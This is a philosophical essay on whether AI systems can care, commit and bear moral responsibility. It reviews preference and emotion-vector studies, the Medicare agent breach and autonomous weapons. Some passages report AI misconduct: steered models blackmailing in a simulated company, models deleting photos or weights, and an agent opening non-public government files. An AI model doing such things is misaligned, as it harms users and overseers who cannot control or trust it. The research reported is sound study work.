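On a functional account, caring about something means preferring it steadily, giving up other things for it and noticing what affects it. Biologists study animals in this way. Hermit crabs, for example, put up with stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. To count as caring, a machine would need to show the same pattern of behaviour, whatever it is made of.

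Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for steady preferences in 20 language models. They had the models carry out whichever tasks the models chose, since people often say they prefer one thing and then choose another. In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that training explains the pattern in any obvious way, since developers want their models to do tedious work.

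They also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Some models tended to pick an option because of its position in the list, and leaving out the worst of these weakened the correlation to −0.60. With the same models left out, there was no reliable trend between capability and cycles in choices among occupational tasks.

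A steady preference should also stay the same when the question is asked in a different way. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats. Three models gave too few usable answers to include in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance in preferences between models depended on the format, and only 12.4% would persist if it changed.

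This was a small study by one author, and other evidence conflicts with it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that models choosing between investments responded to the economic content of the options and not to irrelevant features. Perhaps models have steady preferences about investments and short tasks but not about their own shutdown. If so, their preferences are least steady on the subject most relevant to whether they care about themselves.

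Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would make sacrifices to avoid outcomes such as shutdown or deletion. They told each model to collect as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, but warned that choosing 3 would also bring one of these outcomes, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. A model that cared about the outcome should give up the extra points once the stakes are high enough. Across eight models and six kinds of outcome, only 5 of the 48 combinations showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. However, the models may not have believed the threats, and the points were worth nothing outside the game.

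Tagliabue and Dung tried a richer test with three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model could move between four virtual rooms and read letters from users. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it liked, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some of the 90 sessions, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20.

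| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 favourite, 2.0 criticism | 6.0 favourite, 4.0 criticism | 3.6 favourite, 3.3 criticism |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 favourite, 2.3 criticism | 3.8 favourite, 3.6 criticism | 2.5 favourite, 4.6 criticism |
| Sonnet 3.7 | About 2.6 favourite, 2.4 criticism | 3.3 favourite, 2.8 criticism | 2.3 favourite, 5.8 criticism |

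*Average number of letters read per session*

Of the three models, Opus 4 looks the most like something that cares about its favourite topics, since it kept reading about them when they cost ten times as much as criticism. But it started with 200 free coins, and its average session would have cost only 194 even if it had paid a separate entry fee for every letter. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for. Opus 4 therefore gave up very little, and the other two models may have pursued coins only to make a number go up.

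A stronger test would require a model to give up something it favors in its other choices. For instance, if a model avoids tedious tasks, experimenters could offer to help a user in exchange for the model converting long lists of numbers into Roman numerals. If the model converted more numbers for a greater benefit to the user, and the rate of exchange stayed about the same however they worded the offer, that would be evidence that it cares. A rate that varied widely with the wording would be evidence against this.

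Even if a model passed, not everyone would be convinced that it cares, because the paperclip maximiser would pass too. A defender of the functional account can accept this and say that the maximiser does care, even though its goal is stupid.

### Why saying so proves little

Asking a model whether it cares is unlikely to settle the question, because language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who care about things, and developers then train them to talk about themselves in particular ways. When Tagliabue and Dung were choosing models for their questionnaire, most commercial ones refused to answer up to 80–100% of the time. They point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are no evidence that it has none. Nor would a model's complaints be evidence of suffering if developers had trained it to say that it suffers.

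Robert Long, who founded the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, discussed a Claude model's reports of loneliness between conversations in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He didn't want to dismiss such claims but saw reasons to doubt them. One obvious reason is that the model isn't processing a conversation during that time, so it's hard to see when it could have been lonely.

More careful questioning helps only a little. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes a study in which Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier, and also asked them to rate conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, so each accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The researchers had written the transcripts into the prompt as though the model had taken part. A model could therefore answer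 consistently just by judging how pleasant such a conversation would usually be for someone, much as a person can say which of two films is sadder without feeling sad.

### What measurements of internal states add

Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model uses to represent the text it is processing. Changing these numbers can show whether an internal state affects what the model does, which researchers cannot establish by asking the model.

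In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a pattern of activations, or "vector", for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. To get each vector, they averaged the model's activations across the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across the other emotions.

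They then asked the model to choose between activities in 4,032 pairings drawn from a list of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess player's Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If two activities were evenly matched beforehand, the model would choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Such changes also affected the model's behavior in a simulated company, where making it more "desperate" and less "calm" raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

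So the emotional language is more than a surface feature of the model's output. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting pattern of activity that represented the assistant's own emotional state. The model used the same emotion vectors for itself, its users and characters in stories. The researchers compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. Even a calm novelist has to think about desperation to work out what a desperate character would do next, and changing those thoughts would change the plot.

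A state that responds to what happens to the model itself would therefore be stronger evidence. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report something like this in 25 openly available models. They compared sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger and other things that resemble pain. The pattern they found responded when someone directed harm at the model, but not when a user described their own suffering. Patterns for fear and negative emotion did the opposite.

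Tagliabue and colleagues then added the pain pattern to some of the models and offered them buttons with harmful effects. The altered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% for unaltered models. This happened even when pressing the button did not relieve the "pain". They think that the pattern disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape. A state that leads a model to delete itself without any relief is weak evidence that the model cares what happens to it, although people in pain can also lash out or hurt themselves.

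Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that an emotion has to reorganise how a system works. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up her decisions, and these changes last for a while. They say that the emotion vectors affect Claude's output without reorganising its processing in this way. Williams, more cautiously, says that key aspects of pleasant and unpleasant states remain untested in language models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that evidence of a system's own emotions would have to track that system's history, since a model could learn how fear, anger and joy relate from human writing.

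Together these suggest looking for a state that the supplier's program enters when one of its own deliveries is going wrong, but not when it reads about another firm's late van. The state should draw the program's processing towards the problem and last until the program has put things right. Finding such a state would be good evidence of caring on the functional account and some evidence on Frankfurt's. On Jonas's account, we would also have to know what the program needs the delivery for.

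### "Never" and "not yet"

Some people think computation could never amount to caring, whatever researchers find inside a machine. John Searle remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Likewise, a program that simulates hunger doesn't need food. Its owner can pause it, copy it and restore it from a backup, so it is hard to say what it could lose permanently.

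The argument is strongest if caring depends on having needs. It is weaker if caring is a way of organising one's aims, because a computer that organises its aims that way really does organise them, just as a computer that adds two numbers really does add them. The argument also applies only to computation on its own, whereas Man and Damasio's robot would combine computation with a body to look after.

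Others treat "machines don't care" as an empirical claim about present systems. Goldenberg and Gross would say that a language model has emotions if someone showed the right changes in its processing, and they don't require a biological body. They point out that a threatened group can show something like fear, with narrower attention and faster decisions, although no single body contains it. Even Denning and Rousse wrote only that language models can't yet make promises.

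An advantage of this view is that evidence could change its supporters' minds, but evidence can't establish what caring is. Someone who accepts the functional account could take the models' dislike of tedium as a small sign of caring, while Jonas wouldn't count it as a sign. Repeating the experiment with 200 models wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

The argument that commitment requires care needs only the weaker claim that present machines don't care. For language models, this claim is nearly certain on Jonas's account. It is likely on Frankfurt's, because the models' aims seem to depend so much on instructions and wording. On the functional account it is still a reasonable guess, but better-designed experiments or the next generation of models could overturn it. Anyone who argues that no machine will ever commit to anything has to defend something like Jonas's account and explain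 why engineers could never build a machine with needs.

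## Whether a machine can be held responsible

A swindler who makes a promise he doesn't mean is still responsible for breaking it. A machine that can't care may also be unable to commit sincerely, but that alone doesn't show that it can't be responsible. The last step of the thesis, that whatever cannot commit cannot be responsible, therefore needs support from the conditions of responsibility.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) describes an invented case that is useful for testing these conditions. A robot called Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. Jarvis has information that a new fertilizer carries a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater, which could harm people living nearby, but uses it anyway. A human farm manager who did this would be reckless, because he would knowingly take a substantial risk.

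List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent fit to bear responsibility if it controls which option it takes, has or can reasonably get the information it needs to assess the options morally, and can judge right from wrong and act on its judgments. List assumes that these three conditions are enough. Other philosophers would add that blaming the agent has to make sense.

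### Control and knowledge

Jarvis controls its choice in a modest sense if the old fertilizer was also available and Jarvis would have used it had it estimated the risk to be higher. A sprinkler that spreads whatever is in its tank has no such control. This kind of control doesn't require care, since a chess program also selects its moves by comparing them.

It is harder to say whether Jarvis knows what it is doing. It has the 20% figure, but one could doubt that it understands what the figure is about. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. If she is right, a machine without feelings could predict every illness in the village and still not know what it was doing to the villagers.

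A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet we hold them responsible if they injure someone. Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering, such as fear and grief. That is reasonable, but it means they understand pain partly by comparing it with those other kinds of suffering and partly from what other people tell them. A machine can also learn about pain from what people tell it, and it isn't clear how much the comparison adds.

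*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) points out that the people around a machine may lack control and knowledge too. Perhaps nobody at Shill & Co. knows which fertilizer Jarvis picked. List warns against inferring that a machine like Jarvis must be responsible because otherwise nobody is. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

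### Aims that someone else installed

Hakli and Mäkelä think a machine would also lack control over its own aims. In an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired them.

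Their argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth works less, because after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves working as Ann does, and she approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

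According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are in Beth's position. A robot needs an objective before it can do anything, even learn, so its engineers have to supply one, such as a reward to maximise. The robot can't get rid of this objective, which guides whatever it learns later. If Jarvis's objective is the value of the potato crop, its choice of fertilizer comes from an aim it didn't choose and can't drop.

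People don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters. They imagine a man who takes his values from a tyrannical soldier father and becomes a mercenary, but gives up nearly all those values after a few years of killing and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way.

But people also start life with drives they can't get rid of, such as hunger and the fear of pain, and these guide what they learn. These drives come from evolution rather than another agent, but Hakli and Mäkelä accept that an aim can be compelled without another agent's involvement. If these drives undermine responsibility, the mercenary isn't responsible for his killings. If he is still responsible as long as he can revise most of the values he builds on them, then a robot that could do the same would be responsible too. Their argument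 is more convincing about present systems, whose makers can retrain them at will, than about every possible robot.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also does little to support the thesis, because they reach the same conclusion about machines without relying on commitment. On their view, a robot might not be responsible even if it cared deeply about the villagers' water.

### Responding to moral reasons

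Care is more plausibly necessary for responding to moral reasons. Véliz adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a zombie is a creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity, or betray its friends, without empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of their behavior.

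She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the person's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it. This makes care a condition of responsibility almost by definition. If the risk to the villagers doesn't matter to Jarvis, it wasn't a reason for Jarvis, whatever Jarvis did about it.

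Someone could reject the definition and say that the risk is a reason not to use the fertilizer whether or not anyone cares about it. On this view, responding to the reason just means adjusting to it. We could then test Jarvis. If we tell it that the village well is right beside the field, it should stop using the fertilizer. If we tell it which football team the villagers support, its decision shouldn't change.

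Véliz also wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This seems right for a program that screens job applicants. But users now regularly give language models reasons, and often get a different answer as a result. The models also change their answers for bad reasons. For example, requests for flower emojis changed how some of them described themselves. Responding to reasons requires telling good ones from bad ones, and current models do this unevenly.

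List asks whether an agent is "conversable", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. People can challenge a conversable agent with moral reasons and expect it to justify what it did. List describes two ways to build moral judgment into a machine. Engineers could program it with moral rules or train it on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. It is easier to verify beforehand that a system will follow rules, but moral rules are extremely hard to write down, and training may capture human judgment better. Neither method requires anything to matter to the machine. List did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed when he was writing.

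The swindler isn't moved by the hospital's need for antibiotics, but he is still responsible, so responsibility can't depend on caring about the people one harms. Véliz can accept this, because she holds that responsibility requires only sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The swindler has that capacity. He also has the capacity to care, though he doesn't use it.

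### Whether blame makes sense

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), the philosopher Kenneth Himma gives a reason not to blame Jarvis even if it could do everything List requires. He finds it irrational to praise or censure anything that isn't conscious, because praise and censure make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

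The strength of this argument depends on what blame is for. If the villagers blame a human manager so that he will feel guilty about what he did, blaming a robot that feels nothing would be pointless. But they may mainly want him to change his conduct, and a robot could do that. They may also want him to acknowledge that he wronged them. Jarvis could say the words, but people who think a program can only imitate regret will say that it has acknowledged nothing.

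In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate moral agency from responsibility. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a set threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were a legal limit on groundwater pollution, an agent that exceeded the limit even once would be evil. On their account, an agent doesn't need free will or mental states, and it can be accountable for what it does without being responsible for it.

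Calling something a moral agent without holding it responsible is unusual, because definitions of a moral agent tend to include being morally responsible for one's actions (Brey 2014). Véliz objects that tornadoes can also operate without human help. But tornadoes probably don't change their own rules, so Floridi and Sanders can exclude them as moral agents.

Their approach would suit an engineer who has to find out which of forty robots polluted a stream and then repair that robot or switch it off. It offers less to the villagers, who can't get reasons or amends from something that is accountable only as the source of a harm. Someone who thinks machines can't answer for decisions could accept nearly all of this approach.

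### Companies as a precedent

List's best argument for responsible machines is that we already hold companies responsible, although a company isn't a human being. He describes the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have accounted for the rest of the responsibility. Well-organised companies can make moral judgments through bodies such as ethics committees, and people can reason with them. He suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, made up of people instead of electronics.

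But a company has members who care. After a ship sinks, its directors can be ashamed, and its crews can refuse to sail until the procedures improve. List considers the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that this doesn't matter as long as the company responds, and that a machine could get the same ability another way.

That is a good answer if responsibility requires only a response to reasons. If it also requires someone to whom the failure could matter, the ferry company has many such people in it and Jarvis has none. List notes that people make up a company, whereas they normally just design and operate an AI system. He infers that AI systems can be more independent of people than companies are, and compares their designers to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do. But adult children can answer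 for themselves. The independence List describes also means that the machine has no members through whom it could feel shame, as a company can.

Hakli and Mäkelä think it is unfair to hold a company morally responsible in its own right, because it can act only through its members, who set its purpose and control their own parts in what it does. They admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, which can run without continuous human control. But if they are right about companies, List can't use companies to show that anything other than a human being is responsible.

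A company also has money, so it can be punished with fines and sued for compensation by the people it has harmed. Jarvis owns nothing, but this is easier to fix than its lack of members. List suggests backing responsible AI systems with assets, guarantees or insurance. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. A fund in Jarvis's name could pay for the villagers' medical treatment, but they would still have no one to ask why their water was worth risking. If Shill & Co. could limit its own losses to that fund, the villagers might also be worse off than if they had sued the company.

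List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, were fit to bear responsibility. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous because there are technical obstacles and other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that responsibility can be transferred to representatives only under rules about group responsibility that need their own justification. Until someone builds a conversable machine, List's proposal depends on the representatives, who are people or companies.

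### Whether people blame machines

Many people seem willing to blame a robot. Kneer and Stuart gave the story of Jarvis to participants in the United States, and 347 of them passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person read one of six versions, in which Jarvis was one of three types of robot and the fertilizer either made many people seriously ill or harmed nobody. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the risk and had acted wrongly, and how much blame it deserved. They answered similar questions about Shill & Co.

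| Type of robot | What it can do | How much participants blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated | Uses concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health | Least |
| Semi-sophisticated | Also uses the concepts of pollution and health, talks with people, and tests guesses about their mental states | More |
| Sophisticated | Also develops something like emotions, for example by associating "distress" with a low battery | About as much as the semi-sophisticated robot |

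Jarvis was aware of the 20% risk in every version, but participants were much less inclined to agree that the simplest robot knew about it. The type of robot accounted for about 35% of the variance in ratings of its knowledge and 13% in ratings of blame, with the effects of the outcome set aside. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it.

The emotions had no detectable effect on blame. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't require something to have feelings before they blame it. The evidence isn't strong, because a low battery is a poor model of distress and participants may not have thought the sophisticated robot felt anything.

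Kneer and Stuart also concluded that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more capable. Participants rated the company, Shill & Co., as less reckless, and its conduct as less wrong, when it used one of the more capable robots. But the drop in how much they blamed the company narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this conclusion needs more support.

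*Guilty Artificial Minds*, an earlier experiment, compared a robot with a person and a corporation, and participants blamed all three to a fairly similar degree. Participants had the option of saying that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but they mostly didn't take it. They blamed the robot less when its action did harm than when it did none. Kneer and Stuart suggest that this is because people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. In the fertilizer experiment, by contrast, the outcome had no significant effect on how much people blamed the robot.

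These results don't show that a robot deserves blame. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs deserved it. Participants may have imagined Jarvis as having a mind that no such robot would have. If they held back from blaming the robot to avoid excusing the humans, their ratings partly reflect what they wanted blame to achieve rather than what the robot deserved.

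The experiments make it harder to claim that blaming something without feelings obviously misuses the word "blame", since so many competent speakers seem ready to do it. Himma could still be right that they are being irrational, but he can't show it from how people ordinarily talk.

### The Medicare hearing

A 2026 case shows whom people ask for reasons when a machine does something that none of its makers intended. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later.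 OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He appeared on 6 October. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

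Kwon said that OpenAI had waited so long because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes this explanation and his admission that the response "was not good enough". Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that people there had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports that he said they should, in retrospect, have told the ministers.

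Kwon also offered amends, saying that OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor the training of new models more closely. He said the company would support a legal duty to report such breaches. The Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law.

None of the reported questions went to the agent. Investigators may learn a lot from records of what it did, and List supports a proposal to equip AI systems with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to keep such records. But reading these records is different from asking the agent for its reasons.

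Kwon answered most fully about the delay, for which people were responsible. He called the breach itself accidental and said it should not have happened. He did not give the kind of reason for opening the files that a person gives for her own act, presumably because nobody at OpenAI had chosen to open them. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does only if they operated it, authorised its use or helped to design it. OpenAI did all three, so it was easy to know whom to summon. Shill & Co., by contrast, could try to refer the villagers to whoever built Jarvis.

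The hearing also shows how a company answers through its members. Kwon described what other people at OpenAI had been thinking and apologised on behalf of all of them. Some of them may really have been ashamed. This supports the objection that List's analogy leaves out the people who care, but it doesn't show that the agent couldn't be responsible. The committee would probably have summoned OpenAI even if everyone in the room had believed the agent cared about Medicare, just as it might summon an employer to explain what an employee had done.

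## Whether anyone is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

The Australian committee knew whom to summon about the Medicare breach, but when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the people who built or used it may not deserve blame.

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary products, where everyone roughly knows how to divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manufacturer that tells buyers what a product will do gives them control of it, and therefore responsibility for it.

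Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learns an office building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings after it sold them. They weren't defective either, because anything that learns by trial and error will make errors. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, and he thought society was unlikely to give them up.

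In a footnote, Matthias allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession, because it makes someone responsible for putting the machine to work, if not for what it did later. Many replies to his argument start from this point. He also discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together, although a law that made manufacturers pay for every stranded executive would close only the legal gap.

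### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Most people can accept that a missed meeting was nobody's fault, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that we can't accept this so easily about deaths in war. His subject was autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that bombing them would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

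Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. Rules such as the one against attacking civilians also need someone to apply to. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

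He then considers who could be responsible for the bombing, beginning with the designers. If they warned the military that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever sent it out anyway. The more the aircraft learns from its own experience, the less its designers can predict or control what it does. Like List, Sparrow compares the designers to the parents of adult children.

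The commander seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow agrees that she would also be responsible for autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But armies want these weapons partly because they expect them to be more accurate than shells, and unlike shells, they choose their own targets. If the aircraft really chose to bomb the column, the commander's orders influenced that choice without determining it, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish her for it.

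The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow holds that nothing can be morally responsible unless it can be punished. The army could lock the aircraft in a hangar, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the aircraft suffered. People would also have to take that suffering seriously enough to feel they had done the aircraft a serious wrong if it turned out that another one had dropped the bomb. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. Building one that did would defeat its purpose, since armies want robots so that they can fight without risking anyone who matters.

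Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to answer for those choices. He concludes that using such weapons is unjust to somebody, because either no one is responsible for the deaths or an officer is punished for something she couldn't control. He didn't apply this argument to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still similar enough to other long-range weapons.

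Sparrow shifts between answerability and accountability. The victims' relatives want to know who is responsible and why, but he rules out the commander because punishing her would be unfair. She might still owe them an answer, so he may have ruled her out too quickly.

### Does the aircraft's choice clear everyone else?

Sparrow's case against punishing the aircraft is hard to fault if punishment has to hurt. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) supports him with the example of a man about to be whipped, who may get a mouth guard but not an anaesthetic. Someone could reply that punishment is also meant to prevent further crimes. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam have suggested giving military robots a "guilt" score that triggers a reprimand when it gets too high. This might protect the next column of soldiers, but it leaves nobody responsible for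 what happened to the first column, as Champagne and Tonkens point out about reprogramming.

Sparrow's argument that no person is responsible is weaker. It relies on a general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But a woman who hires an assassin is guilty of murder, even though the assassin is an adult who could have refused. The commander didn't want the surrendering soldiers dead, so she is more like a nightclub owner who hires a bouncer with a record of beating customers and tells him to be gentle. The owner bears some responsibility for the next beating even though the bouncer chose to do it.

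The comparison with child soldiers also partly works against Sparrow. People don't usually excuse adults who send children into battle on the ground that children are hard to control. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, but not of the killings those children committed. By analogy, a commander could be guilty of sending out the aircraft without being guilty of the bombing.

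Whether the commander is guilty of anything depends largely on what she knew. Suppose testing shows that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers in 2% of its encounters with them. It will probably hold its fire in any one encounter, but over 100 encounters we should expect about two unlawful attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. A commander who has seen these figures can't say that such an attack was unforeseeable. Designers who hid the figures, or never ran the tests, are to blame too.

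Sparrow could reply that the 2% consists of choices, unlike the wind that blows a shell off course. But it's hard to see why this should excuse the commander. She can't control the aircraft's reasons or the wind, and in both cases she knows roughly how often things go wrong.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots*, by Himmelreich (2019), turns this idea into a definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and wouldn't occur if she didn't. Both have to hold in all relevantly similar situations, not only in the one that happens to arise. The definition gives different results for different descriptions of the same patrol:

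| Outcome | If she orders the patrol | If she doesn't | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft patrols the valley | Occurs | Doesn't occur | Yes |
| Soldiers who surrender to the aircraft face a 2% risk of attack | Occurs | Doesn't occur | Yes |
| The aircraft bombs this particular column | Usually doesn't occur | Doesn't occur | No |

Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to help make the commander responsible, even though she can't control which column the aircraft bombs. If it were certain to attack one of two columns, she would control whether one of them was attacked, even though she couldn't say which.

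In his own example, unlike Sparrow's, the drone wrongly identifies the soldiers as legitimate targets. But his definition also covers Sparrow's aircraft, because it requires only that the outcome depend on the order, whatever the aircraft's reasons. It doesn't cover a commander who has no real choice about deploying the aircraft. If a general has ordered her to send it, she may not control even the risk.

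Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that Sparrow had considered each person too much in isolation. Armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels, and each level limits what the one below can do. If the aircraft works within this system, its designers and its military and civilian superiors can each be responsible for part of what it does. A minister approved the purchase, a general wrote the rules for opening fire, and the commander chose the valley.

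Sharing blame among several people helps when each of them did something wrong. One official may have cut the testing budget, and another may have ignored a report of an earlier attack, and neither can escape blame by pointing to the other. But if everybody acted reasonably, there is no blame to share, however long the chain of command is.

Everyone involved may have acted reasonably. Suppose human pilots attack surrendering soldiers in 5% of their encounters with them, while an autonomous aircraft does so in 2%. Over 100 encounters, replacing the pilots would prevent about three unlawful attacks. A commander who sends the aircraft for this reason seems to have done the right thing, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the two attacks that still occur.

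Sparrow's principle seems to imply that she should send the pilots, since after each of their five attacks there would be someone to put on trial, but few of the soldiers trying to surrender would prefer this. Sparrow could answer that the figures wouldn't stay at 5% and 2% for long, because armies that no longer fear prosecution will try less hard to avoid atrocities. That is a reasonable worry, but it's a prediction about how armies behave, and it is less convincing if commanders can still be prosecuted for sending out aircraft they know to be dangerous.

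*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems needn't create a responsibility gap and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Daniel Tigard went further in 2020 and denied that technology creates one. He described holding others responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machines. After the bombing, people could demand an explanation from the army, insist on changes to the aircraft and condemn the officers who were careless.

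Tigard's view is persuasive about explanations and changes but less so about blame, because even under a flexible practice there can be nobody to blame when no one was careless. A defender of the responsibility gap could also object that if we describe the practice loosely enough, no death could ever show that a gap exists.

### Gaps that armies create

Some recent replies focus less on what a machine is than on how armies organise themselves. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons as if one replaced the other. It argues that armies mostly use people and software together, and that it is a mistake to treat an accountability gap as inevitable. A chapter called *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) says that any accountability gap comes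 from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology itself.

This changes the argument by giving the relatives someone else to accuse. If a ministry deploys an aircraft without deciding who will answer for it, the ministry is to blame for the gap, even if nobody is to blame for the bombing. But the claim that every gap arises this way is probably too strong. An army could test its aircraft thoroughly, keep good records and name a responsible officer, and the aircraft could still do something the tests gave no reason to expect.

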